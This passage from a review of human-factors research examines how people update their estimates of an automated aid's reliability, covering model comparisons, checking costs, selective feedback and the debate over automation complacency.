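The two-kernel rule had the best total in seven of the eight groups. In the other, the start-low group in the second experiment, the model based on recalling a single, probably recent, decision came first. That result depended heavily on one person who answered unusually, and without that person the two-kernel rule came first there too. The plain delta rule came second in five groups.

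The beta-binomial model's main assumption is that the aid's reliability stays constant. This was true in the constant group, where the aid was 75% reliable throughout, but the model still did worse there than the no-learning baseline. People in that group kept responding to the latest outcome even though nothing about the aid had changed. Contingent sampling did worse than the baseline in all eight groups.

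One model clearly did better than the others for 83% of participants, or about 200 people. The table shows the percentage of these people in each group for whom each model did best. It combines the three memory models, and rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Group | Two-kernel | Delta | Memory models | Change-point | Beta-binomial | No updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 42 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
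| Low reliability | 37 | 15 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| Start-high | 37 | 11 | 7 | 37 | 0 | 7 |
| Start-low | 22 | 17 | 30 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Constant | 26 | 9 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Large drop | 17 | 22 | 30 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| Medium drop | 48 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 26 |
| Small drop | 21 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 47 |

The two-kernel rule did not account for a majority of these people in any group. In the small-drop group, it had the best total BIC even though the no-updating model fitted more than twice as many people. This can happen because people for whom the models differ greatly affect the total most, so a minority who respond strongly to the aid can outweigh a larger number who respond weakly.

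Averages can also misrepresent how people learn. If 30 people each lower their estimate suddenly, but at different moments, their average will fall smoothly, as though everyone were learning gradually. Hu and colleagues (2019) had earlier fitted a model with a delta-rule component to trust averaged over a group. The model fitted well, but that doesn't show whether any individual learns that way.

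Strickland and colleagues checked whether people in different categories had behaved differently in the second experiment. Those in the two-kernel category responded strongly to the latest outcome and more weakly to the aid's long-run reliability. Those in the change-point category hardly responded to the latest outcome but followed the long-run reliability to some extent. These look like two distinct ways of learning. The memory category is less convincing, because the model in which people recall a single decision visibly failed to reproduce some of the patterns in the answers of the people it fitted best.

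People may also distort their beliefs when they turn them into numbers, for example by giving less extreme answers than they should. Strickland and colleagues repeated the analysis with an adjustment for consistent distortions of this kind, and the two-kernel rule still came first and the delta rule second. They could not meaningfully apply the adjustment to the no-updating model, so the repeated analysis provides little evidence about how many people failed to learn.

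### People who seemed not to learn

Strickland and colleagues report that the no-updating model was the best for 7% to 47% of the clearly classified participants, depending on the group, but their breakdown shows 4% in the large-drop group.

The slider returned to 50 after each vessel, so these people had to place it again each time, and their answers could still vary a good deal. The classification means only that the aid's record did not explain the variation well enough to justify a more complicated model.

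Strickland and colleagues suggest that some of them may not have been trying to learn. That is plausible for students who took part for course credit, but it does not explain why the no-updating share in the third experiment was 47% when the aid's reliability dropped by 20 points, 26% when it dropped by 40 and 4% when it dropped by 60. If the groups were otherwise alike, each should have had about as many people who weren't trying. The percentages imply only about 20 clearly classified people per group, but the difference between 47% and 4% is still unlikely to be chance.

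Many people in the small-drop group had probably learned something, but too little for the analysis to detect. The average slow learning rate in that group was 0.01. At that rate, 40 decisions from a 70% reliable aid would lower an estimate from 85% to about 80%, while the noise in people's answers had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A no-updating fit is therefore weak evidence that someone's belief didn't change, especially if the aid's reliability hardly changed.

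*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019) used another task with changing probabilities. People sorted items into categories, and the probability of each category changed without warning. The study examined each person's decision criterion, the point at which they switched from choosing one category to the other. A model with a fixed criterion was not the best fit for any participant, which suggests that everyone adapted. This study inferred learning from choices, so people may adjust their choices more readily than the numbers they report, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

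### Do people really update in steps?

Gallistel and colleagues developed the change-point model to explain why people's reported estimates of a proportion often stay the same for many observations and then change suddenly. Their participants watched someone draw coloured rings from a box, one at a time, on a computer screen, and used a slider to show what proportion they thought were a given colour. The proportion changed from time to time without warning. Gallistel had already argued, in a talk announced by the Rutgers University Center for Cognitive Science (2013), that people do not update their estimates with every observation, contrary to existing theories.

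In that experiment the true proportion also changed in steps, so the steps in participants' answers might have followed those changes. Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, changed the proportion smoothly instead. They still found steps in every participant's answers and took this as evidence against gradual learning.

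The effort of moving the slider is another possible explanation. Participants could repeat an answer just by clicking a button already under the cursor, but to change it they had to move to the slider, drag it to a new position and go back to the button.

Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2020), in *Further perceptions of probability*, challenged the case for stepwise learning by fitting both kinds of model to eight datasets from three laboratories. Models that update after every observation consistently fitted best. They argued that earlier researchers had rejected such models mainly because the answers looked stepped, without comparing the models quantitatively.

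The team then tested the effect of effort directly in a second paper with the same main title, *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024). Sixty people each made 2,000 estimates while the proportion of blue rings rose and fell smoothly. Half used the original slider. For the others, the slider moved with the mouse, so changing an answer took little effort. The researchers also told half of each group that the contents of the box might change, and told the rest nothing about this. The table gives the average number of draws between changes of answer.

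| | Not told that the box might change | Told that it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an answer took little effort | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Changing an answer took more effort | 39.6 | 10.1 |

People kept an answer much longer when changing it took more effort. The figure of 39.6 is imprecise because two people in that group averaged more than 100 draws between changes, but the difference between 5.0 and 10.1 is in the same direction. A long run of identical answers can therefore partly reflect how hard it is to enter a new one.

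People also changed their answers more often when they knew that the box might change, so effort was not the only influence. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that participants used the instructions and the task design to work out how often to update. Some people in the ship experiments may therefore have learned slowly because they had no reason to expect a change.

People who changed their estimates infrequently could still be accurate. The most accurate group had been told that the probability might change and used the more laborious slider. Its average error was 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for people who had the same information and the easier slider. Gallistel and colleagues could fairly reply that holding an estimate and then revising it can be an effective way to follow a changing probability. Even with the easier slider, people kept each answer for five to eight draws on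 average, although repeating an answer still took slightly less effort than changing it.

In the ship task, the reset to 50 removed most of the advantage of repeating an answer. The change-point model was still the best for 4% to 37% of the clearly classified participants, so it may describe how some people really learn. The task was also short, with at most 160 observations per participant, while studies that support the model have tended to give each person thousands. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experienced operators may come to update in steps.

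### How a pause would appear in the estimates

None of the eight models allows learning to pause when another task demands attention. The no-updating model applies to a whole session, so it would probably miss someone who learned from 100 vessels, stopped for the next 30 and then started again. Researchers could test for such pauses by letting the learning rate differ between quiet and busy periods and checking whether it falls towards zero during busy periods.

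A rate near zero could still mean either that she never saw the errors or that she saw them but gave them no weight, so researchers would also have to check what she had noticed.

Her estimates after the busy period could show whether she had kept track of the aid's performance during it. Suppose the aid made many errors while her answer stayed at 90%. If she had been counting them without changing her answer, her estimate should fall sharply when she next revises it, even if the aid has just made a correct decision. If she had not been counting them, she should start from 90% and adjust only for what the aid does afterward.

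## Learning when outcomes are slow or costly to check

Unlike the participants in the ship task, operators at work often have to find out for themselves whether an aid was right. A passport officer who accepts a face-recognition match may never learn whether it was correct, and has little time to check. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* mentions target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

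When outcomes take effort to check and time is short, an operator will probably check fewer of them, and her estimate of the aid's reliability may stop changing when the reliability does. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. An experimenter would have to make outcomes take effort to check, vary the time available, change the aid's reliability partway through, and ask for a reliability judgement after every decision.

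Some studies cover parts of that design. In *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks*, Kerstholt (1996) examined whether the costs of information and of actions determined how people responded while supervising a running athlete, whose fitness could decline slowly or quickly. They did this under both low and high time pressure. No automated aid advised them, so they had no reliability to judge.

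In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people a decision aid in a simulation of managing uninhabited vehicles to study how accurately they used its advice under time pressure and how much workload they felt. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when operators can choose how much information about the advice they see. Neither question is about how people's estimates of reliability change.

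Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a computer model of how people decide whether to obtain an automated assistant's help in a visual search, and whether to rely on it. The model learns from stored experiences, and its estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled people's ratings. However, deciding whether to obtain advice is different from deciding whether to check afterwards if it was right.

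Claims about people's beliefs when outcomes are hard to check are therefore inferences. They are based on experiments that measured what people look up when looking takes effort, and on the delta rule, which predicts how an estimate should change when many outcomes go unseen.

### How small costs change what people look up

Even a little extra effort can discourage people from looking something up. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior* (2004), Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu let people either consult information on a screen or rely on their memory of it, and varied the effort of consulting the screen. People relied on memory even when the difference in effort was small, and even though this led to more errors. Gray and Fu argued that people use whichever method takes the least effort at that moment, without deliberately weighing the options.

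Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Memory after Interruption*, tried to make use of this tendency. If people memorise more when information is harder to reach, then making it harder to reach might help them resume a task after an interruption. They point out that most work already involves such difficulty, since even opening a document or an email takes some time and effort.

An operator can rely on memory in the same way. She already has an estimate of the aid's reliability, but to check whether it classified the last vessel correctly, she would have to open a register two clicks away. Using the remembered estimate does no harm as long as the aid stays the same, but she cannot learn from memory that the aid has changed.

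Christopher Wickens's SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy, value) model of visual attention suggests another reason why people check less. According to the model, people look at part of a display more often if it stands out, if they expect to find something new there and if the information matters to them. They look less often if doing so takes effort, such as turning the head. Suppose an operator has to turn to a second screen to see the raw radar data. Turning takes the same effort every day, but a long run of correct decisions by the aid makes her less likely to expect an error there, so she may look less often.

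Time pressure also reduces how much people look up. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, 93 regional airline pilots looked up information to reach a diagnosis and a decision in six scenarios. Under time pressure, they searched much less and their diagnoses were much less accurate.

People under time pressure also get less out of the information they can consult. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions without a time limit, and then answered them again with a system for searching the medical literature. Searching under low time pressure raised the proportion of correct answers from 36.1% to 64.7%, while searching under high time pressure raised it only from 30.7% to 41.0%. The hurried participants may have searched less or read less carefully, and either would be a problem for an operator who has to look up outcomes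 in a hurry.

People can also gather too much information. Kerstholt notes that earlier studies had consistently found that when a system was visibly deteriorating, people preferred to gather information before acting, even when acting immediately would have produced better results. But an operator whose aid has become less reliable gets no such visible sign, because she has not looked up the errors that would alert her.

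### Checking an alarm against the raw data

Research on alarms provides more direct evidence about checking. When an alarm sounds, a person can respond to it, ignore it or first look at the raw data. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) meta-analysed experiments on these choices. The analysis treats alarms and silences separately, because one can be reliable when the other is not. An alarm's *positive predictive value* is the proportion of alarms that are genuine, and its *negative predictive value* is the proportion of silences during which nothing is wrong.

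People cross-checked the system less when its predictive value was higher, with a slope of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silences. If these slopes describe changes in proportions, the share of alarms people cross-checked would fall by about 16 percentage points if the share of genuine alarms rose from 60% to 90%. For silences, the same improvement would reduce cross-checking by 27 points. The difference between the two slopes was not quite significant (p = 0.08), so people may not be more sensitive to missed threats than to false alarms.

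People checked the poor systems more, which suggests that they had learned something about the systems they used. It also means that people check a system least when it has a good record. If such a system then gets worse, its users start with the checking habits they formed when it was good.

Schuler also ran experiments in which people did two tasks at once. In one, 125 people performed a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them search images for threats. They could cross-check the aid, and they adjusted their responses using feedback from each trial. Over the session, their behaviour moved towards a strategy that Schuler had calculated to be optimal. In further work, participants accepted somewhat less accurate threat detection so they could pay more attention to the tracking task.

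These participants could check less and still get feedback on how good the aid was. Their lower checking rates therefore show that their reliance changed, but are little evidence of whether learning can pause. An operator who gets feedback only by checking would lose that feedback whenever they didn't check.

All of Schuler's participants had two tasks, so the experiments do not show how much the second task reduced checking. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports separate experiments that varied workload and the effort of checking. When most alarms were false, many people ignored a large share of them, but people who could check whether an alarm was genuine ignored far fewer. The size of this reduction depended on the workload from other tasks, but not on the effort of checking. So a little extra effort will not always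 stop people from checking, especially when an alarm has just drawn their attention to something that may need a response. These experiments measured responses to alarms, so they too do not show what happened to people's beliefs.

Having an aid can also lead people to gather less evidence about the decision itself. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a task in which people watched ships move step by step to work out which one was hostile. They watched for an average of 15.85 steps with an aid and 20.01 without one, and were more accurate with it. Displaying more of the aid's reasoning did not significantly change the number of steps. Stopping earlier saved time and did no harm on average, but an operator who does so is also less likely to notice that the aid has picked the wrong ship.

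### What partial checking does to an estimate

The delta rule can show how much incomplete checking might slow a person's learning. Suppose an operator estimates an aid's reliability at 0.90, which is correct, and the aid's reliability then falls to 0.60. Her learning rate is 0.10. She checks each decision with probability *q*, and leaves her estimate alone when she does not check. After *t* decisions, her estimate will on average be:

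E[*r*ₜ] = 0.60 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.10*q*)ᵗ

If she checks every decision, *q* is 1 and each decision closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average. If she checks only a fifth of them, each decision closes a fiftieth of the gap on average.

She might instead count every unchecked decision as correct. Her estimate then moves after every decision, but towards 1 − 0.40*q* rather than 0.60. The table shows both versions after 40 decisions.

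| Share of decisions she checks | Estimate if she ignores unchecked decisions | Estimate if she counts them as correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Half | 0.639 | 0.801 |
| A fifth | 0.734 | 0.920 |
| A twentieth | 0.845 | 0.979 |
| None | 0.900 | 0.999 |

An operator who checks a fifth of the decisions and ignores the rest still overestimates the aid's reliability by 13 points after 40 decisions, because she has seen only about eight outcomes. Each of those outcomes moved her estimate as much as it would have if she had checked every decision. A researcher who assumed that she had seen all 40 outcomes would infer a learning rate of about 0.02 and might conclude that she was paying little attention to the aid's errors.

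If she counts unchecked decisions as correct, her estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.92 while the aid's error rate quadruples. This is worse than a pause, because she becomes more confident in the aid as it becomes less reliable. The data would also look different from those of a pause, because her estimate would keep changing.

The calculation assumes that she picks decisions to check at random, that every check reveals the truth, and that her learning rate stays constant. The estimates in the table are averages over many people. Even if she checked every decision, her own estimate would typically be about 11 points above or below the average, because a learning rate of 0.10 makes it respond to chance runs of successes and errors. With a rate of 0.03, closer to the slow rates fitted to the ship data, her estimate would reach 0.69 if she checked every decision and 0.84 if she checked a fifth of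 them.

Random checking is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose she checks advice that looks odd, and so checks half of the aid's errors but only a tenth of its correct decisions. She then checks 26% of all decisions, and the aid is right in only 23% of those. If she ignores the unchecked decisions, her estimate will approach 0.23. If she counts them as correct, it will approach 0.80. The first estimate is well below the true figure of 0.60, and the second is well above it.

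Suppose instead that every outcome reaches her, but 30 decisions late. For the first 30 decisions after the change, she hears only about the aid's earlier, better performance, so her estimate stays at 0.90 on average. It then falls at the full rate and averages 0.70 after 40 decisions. She learns from every outcome she receives, but an experimenter who stopped after 30 decisions would see what looked like a complete pause in learning. The example assumes that she still connects each late outcome with the aid's advice, which may be hard after 30 more vessels.

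These calculations suggest how the missing experiment could distinguish a shortage of evidence from a failure to learn from it. Participants would press a button to see each outcome, and the experimenter would record every press and compare hurried with unhurried people. If time pressure affects only how often people press the button, both groups should give similar estimates after seeing the same outcomes. If hurried people change their estimates less for each outcome they read, they are learning less from the evidence they obtain.

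### What people assume about outcomes they did not see

In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist (2007) studied decisions with selective feedback, where people learn the outcomes of only some of their choices. An employer, for example, sees how well the applicants he hires perform, but not how well the others would have done. Their results suggest that people fill in a missing outcome with the one they expected rather than ignore the case, so the employer remembers a rejected applicant as one who would have done badly.

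If people treat an automated aid in the same way, the effect on their estimate of its reliability depends on whether they count each unchecked decision as a full success or as a probability of success. An operator who thinks "the aid is usually right, so it was right this time" adds a success to her record for every unchecked decision, and her estimate moves toward 0.92 if she checks a fifth of the decisions. If she instead fills in her current estimate of 0.90, the imagined outcome matches the estimate, so it doesn't change, just as if she had ignored the decision. Elwin and colleagues' findings give reason to take the first possibility seriously, but their participants were learning about cases they had judged themselves, without an aid.

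Denrell and March (2001) described a related problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They named it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. People underestimate an option for longer than they overestimate it, because after a bad early experience they avoid the option and never find out that it is better than it seemed. If the early experience was misleadingly good, they keep choosing the option and soon learn the truth.

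People can assess some automation, such as a photocopier's sorter, only by using it. A user who gives up on the sorter after one jam may avoid it for years.

When a person has to check an aid to learn how reliable it is, the hot stove effect can reverse, because trust reduces checking. Suppose an operator checks decisions in proportion to her doubt, checking 10% of them when her estimate of the aid's reliability is 0.90 and 40% when it is 0.60. With a learning rate of 0.10, a fall in true reliability from 0.90 to 0.60 would at first lower her estimate by an average of 0.003 per decision, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 would at first raise it by 0.012. Her estimate would start to respond four times as fast to an improvement as to an equally large decline, so overestimates would last longer than underestimates.

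This needs testing. It would also be the opposite of what the ship participants did. They received every outcome, and a bad period kept their estimates lower long after the aid had recovered.

People who cannot see outcomes can also judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found that when people received no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it had agreed with them on cases where they felt confident.

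How often a person agrees with an aid tells her about its reliability only if she is accurate herself. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and an operator gets 80% of cases right on her own, with errors unrelated to the aid's. She will agree with a 90% reliable aid 74% of the time and with a 60% reliable one 56% of the time, an 18-point difference she could notice. If she is right only 55% of the time, the same drop in reliability lowers agreement by 3 points.

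Time pressure makes an operator's agreement with the aid harder to interpret, because it can reduce her own accuracy. If hurrying lowers her accuracy from 80% to 60% while the aid's stays at 90%, they will agree 58% of the time, almost the same rate as when only the aid had deteriorated. If she does not realise that her own accuracy has dropped, she may blame the aid. Agreement is also misleading when she and the aid make the same mistakes, for instance when fog makes a trawler look like a patrol boat to both of them.

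### When it is reasonable to stop checking

An operator who checks less may be using her time well. *Automation reliability and decision strategy*, which models how people search for information and decide at different levels of reliability, argues that it makes sense to adapt one's strategy to how reliable the information is. If an unnoticed error takes ten minutes to fix and a check always prevents it, checking one decision by a 90% reliable aid saves a minute on average, so a 30-second check is worth doing. For a 99% reliable aid, the same check saves only six seconds on average, which is less time than it takes.

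Checking also has a value for later decisions, because it can reveal that the aid has changed. Suppose the aid deteriorates once in every 1/*h* decisions on average, the operator needs *k* checks to notice, and each decision made before she notices costs her *d*. If a check costs *c* and she checks a proportion *q* of decisions, the average cost per decision is approximately:

*cq* + *hkd*/*q*

The first term is the loss from checking, and the second is the loss from noticing late. The total is lowest when *q* = √(*hkd*/*c*).

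Suppose the aid deteriorates once in 1,000 decisions, its reliability falls by 30 percentage points when it does, and she needs seven checks to notice. If each error takes five minutes to fix, the drop adds an average of 90 seconds per decision until she notices. She should then check about one decision in seven if a check takes 30 seconds, and about one in fourteen if it takes two minutes. A heavier workload has much the same effect as a longer check, because the time she spends checking comes out of more urgent work.

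So a sensible operator who becomes busier will check less, and her estimate will be slower to reflect changes in the aid's reliability. Under the formula, it is never best for her to stop checking permanently as long as the aid might change, but a short break may be reasonable. If changes are as rare as in this example, there is a 2% chance that one will occur in the next 20 decisions, and she may have something much more important to do in that time.

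To decide when to check an automated aid, a user has to know how often the aid changes, and she learns this partly by checking. Once she stops, the aid can get worse without her noticing, and because it still seems stable, she has little reason to check it again. A break from checking is safe only if something makes her start again, such as a visible failure or a scheduled review.

Slow feedback raises the price of checking as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model of work that machines do and people verify, includes a simple formula for this cost:

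cost of verifying = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the cost of a person's time, *t* is the delay before feedback arrives and *S* is the person's relevant skill. Doubling the delay doubles the cost of verification unless skill also doubles. In the model, people verify a task only if this cost is below a budget, and rules on liability or insurance can raise that budget by making errors more expensive for whoever is responsible. The formula does not describe how anyone's estimate of reliability changes.

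*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) sets out a framework in which people also lose part of their expertise unless they keep building it up. When another checking tool works well, an organisation needs less human expertise to reach the same performance, so keeping people in practice looks wasteful, even though the tool may become unavailable. Combined with the cost formula, this suggests that people who rarely check become less skilled, so each check takes them longer and they check even less. Both works are theoretical, so whether this happens in a particular job would need to be tested.

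### Sampled checks and delayed review

One remedy is to check a random sample of decisions regardless of how much anyone trusts the aid. Suppose a supervisor looks up the outcomes of 20 randomly chosen decisions each day and investigates if six or more were wrong. This would lead to an investigation on about 1% of days if the aid were still 90% reliable, and on about 87% of days if its reliability had fallen to 60%. The sample can stay the same size whether the aid makes 200 decisions a day or 20,000.

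The sample has to include advice that looked right as well as advice the operator rejected. Otherwise it will have the same bias as checking only the cases that look odd. Small changes in reliability are still hard to detect. If an aid falls from 95% to 90% reliable, a rule that flags three or more errors in a daily sample of 20 would detect the fall on only 32% of days. Before the fall, the same rule would raise a false alarm on 8% of days.

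Random samples protect the organisation, but they help the operator's own calibration only if she learns the results. One purpose of delayed review is to show her the outcomes when she has time to study them, using a record of the advice and her decisions from a busy shift. She will still act on an outdated estimate of the system's reliability during the shift, so the method suits work where a few hours' delay does little harm.

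She may learn more from a review if she goes through the cases one by one than if she reads only a percentage. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 0.90 and the review shows that the aid got 12 of 20 decisions right. If she applies the delta rule with a rate of 0.10 to each outcome in turn, her estimate will fall to about 0.64. If she applies it once to the overall percentage, her estimate will fall only to 0.87. This difference is a prediction of the model, and no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of review.

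Some evidence suggests that summaries help. Lu and Yin found that people changed how they used agreement as a guide after they were told about the model's overall performance. Schuler found that people who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who were not. However, the instructions in the third ship experiment had a limited effect, as people seem to have started below the 90% they read about.

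More feedback does not guarantee better calibration either. Holland and Neyedli's participants received the correct answer after every trial, but their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. Feedback combined with payment did change how people used AI advice in an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 450 people, reported in CIOtrends' *Myslíme rychle, pomalu… a teď i uměle*. Participants who received immediate feedback and 20 cents for each correct answer rejected 42% of an AI assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback. The combination also raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on problems that people solved without the assistant, which suggests that much of the benefit came from trying harder rather than from learning how often the assistant was wrong.

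An employer could also train people to gather more evidence. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people study the movements of ships with the help of a machine-learning aid. Training required them to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they could later choose for themselves, they did less of both, though they still performed better than on trials without the aid. Training may improve people's habits for a while, but an organisation that wants a fixed proportion of decisions checked will probably have to keep requiring those checks.

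## What other tasks do to noticing failures and revising trust

Evidence of whether an automated aid was right may be on the operator's screen for several seconds while she is busy with something else. To learn from it, she has to look at the right part of the screen, notice that something is wrong, remember it and revise her estimate of the aid's reliability. A second task could interfere with any of these steps.

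### Watching gauges while flying

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues studied how people supervise automation while doing other work. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. The participant uses a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window. She pumps fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. She also watches four gauges and presses a key when a pointer shifts from its normal position.

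In the main experiment, 24 people did the first two tasks by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key. If they did nothing, the fault disappeared ten seconds after it began.

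The computer's reliability was constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5%) for half of these people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. Its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes for a second group. The computer missed an average of 45 faults per person in each group over the first 100 minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

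The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. People whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose computer had constant reliability kept missing many. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning. The constant-reliability group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

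That partial recovery is striking because the evidence of a breakdown was so strong. If its misses were independent, a computer that caught 56% of faults would miss 16 in a row less than once in 500,000 blocks. But apart from the pointers themselves, the only sign of the breakdown was that the red light no longer came on, which a person concentrating on a joystick can easily overlook.

This effect appeared only when people had other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant.

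But a heavy workload alone did not produce the effect either. During practice, participants did all three tasks by hand, which was more work than they had later, and both groups detected faults at similarly high rates. They began to miss faults when they had other work and a computer was also handling most of the faults. Their instructions had also changed, from giving all three tasks equal attention to concentrating on two, which may explain some of the misses.

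Another experiment in the 1992 report changed the workload directly. People did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, and then the computer took over one of them. When it took over the joystick or fuel task, people responded faster to the gauges. Their accuracy also improved, but the improvement was just short of statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice. So competing work slows people's detection of faults, at least while the work is new to them.

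### How missed failures make an aid look better

Parasuraman and his colleagues measured what people detected but did not measure what they believed about the computer. From the study's design, though, we can work out what someone could have learned from the events she noticed.

The computer's successes were much easier to notice than its failures, because a success turned on a red light and a failure left the green one on. Suppose a participant sees every red light but notices only some of the failures, and judges the computer by the events she has noticed. If the computer's true reliability is *p* and she notices a proportion *d* of its failures, its apparent reliability is:

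*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

| Failures she notices | Apparent reliability when the truth is 87.5% | Apparent reliability when the truth is 56.25% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.5% | 56.25% |
| Half | 93% | 72% |
| A quarter | 97% | 84% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If she notices a quarter of the failures, the worse computer seems almost as good as the better one really is, and the apparent difference between the two shrinks from 31 points to 13. Someone who misses most of a bad computer's failures has little reason to watch it more closely. This may help explain why Parasuraman and colleagues found, to their surprise, no significant difference in detection between people with the 87.5% reliable computer and people with the 56.25% reliable one.

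If an operator's workload increases partway through a shift and she starts to overlook failures, her estimate of the aid's reliability should rise, even though the aid has not improved. Her estimate would stay the same only if she missed successes and failures equally often, or if it was already close to 100%.

Many real systems present their successes and failures just as unequally. An alarm makes a noise when it works but is silent when it fails. Failures can also be the more noticeable events, as when a navigation aid works unnoticed for months and then directs a driver off the road. A busy driver would overlook the successes and might underestimate the aid's reliability.

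### The dispute over "complacency"

Parasuraman and his colleagues called this finding complacency, a term accident investigators already used. NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents defined it partly as "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". To explain it, the researchers drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people can form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same form reinforces that view. If this is right, people stopped questioning the computer when its reliability was constant but kept an open mind when its reliability varied. That would be a pause in learning in the strict sense, but the researchers inferred it from missed faults and did not ask anyone how reliable the computer was.

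In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this use of the word. They argued that a missed failure does not prove that someone was monitoring badly. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some events. To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to show that the operator looked at the automation less often than an ideal observer would have.

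In the gauge task, each fault the computer missed was visible for ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds would catch all of these faults, if she recognised a fault whenever she saw one, but she would need 60 glances per block. With the 87.5% reliable computer, those 60 glances would reveal two faults. If she looked every 30 seconds instead, she would catch only a third of the faults but would have much more time for the joystick and fuel tasks, which the experimenters had told her to put first. A low detection rate could therefore result from a sensible choice.

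Other findings from the experiment are harder to explain in this way. With the 56.25% reliable computer, about one glance in nine would reveal a fault, so looking was more than three times as worthwhile as with the better computer. People who divided their attention ideally should have looked more often and caught a larger share of the faults, but there was no significant difference. The group with the variable computer also caught many more faults than the constant group without doing significantly worse on the joystick or the fuel, so the constant group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely with little harm to their other tasks.

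Neither point is decisive, because the groups were small enough to hide moderate differences. The participants also had to learn how often a glance would catch a failure, which was hard for people who missed most of the failures. Their monitoring may have been reasonable given what they believed, even if a better-informed person would have looked more often. In Schuler's experiments, by contrast, people received feedback on every trial, and their checking moved towards the optimal strategy.

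Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to the criticism in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They kept the word "complacency" but accepted that it needs a standard, and defined an operator as complacent if she monitors less than some optimal amount and the system's performance suffers as a result. They described complacency as a matter of how people allocate attention, and concluded that it arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it.

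Both sides agree that people with other work to do watch reliable automation less and miss some of its failures. They still disagree about how often this is a mistake, and the answer depends on the consequences in each job. An operator learns nothing from a failure she misses, even if watching less was a reasonable risk, so she cannot use it to correct her estimate of the automation's reliability.

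### When automation directs attention

In 2025, researchers in Western Australia reported an experiment on how automation can influence where people look. In a simulation of air traffic control, 192 people watched for aircraft on course to come too close to each other. Some had a simple aid that highlighted conflicts and near misses but left them to resolve the conflicts. Others had a more advanced aid that resolved conflicts itself, and two further groups had both aids. The automation failed once, and the researchers recorded whether people noticed and how quickly.

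When the advanced aid failed but the highlighting still worked, people who had both aids noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the advanced aid, and the proportion who missed it was eight percentage points lower. The highlighting drew their attention to the conflict that the advanced aid had left unresolved.

When the highlighting failed too, the proportion who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Among people who had only the highlighting, it was 42 percentage points higher. They resolved every conflict themselves, so they were more involved in the work than people who had left it to the advanced aid. They appear to have relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, and without it they overlooked the conflict.

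A busy operator may use one system to decide when to check another. If the first system works, she can monitor the second with little effort. If the first fails, she may miss both its failure and the second system's, and then neither will affect her estimates of how reliable the systems are. The experiment did not vary how much other work people had, so it does not show how workload changes this. People also had no earlier failures to learn from, because there was only one, so the results show what they noticed but not how they revised their beliefs.

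### Busy pilots and offers of help

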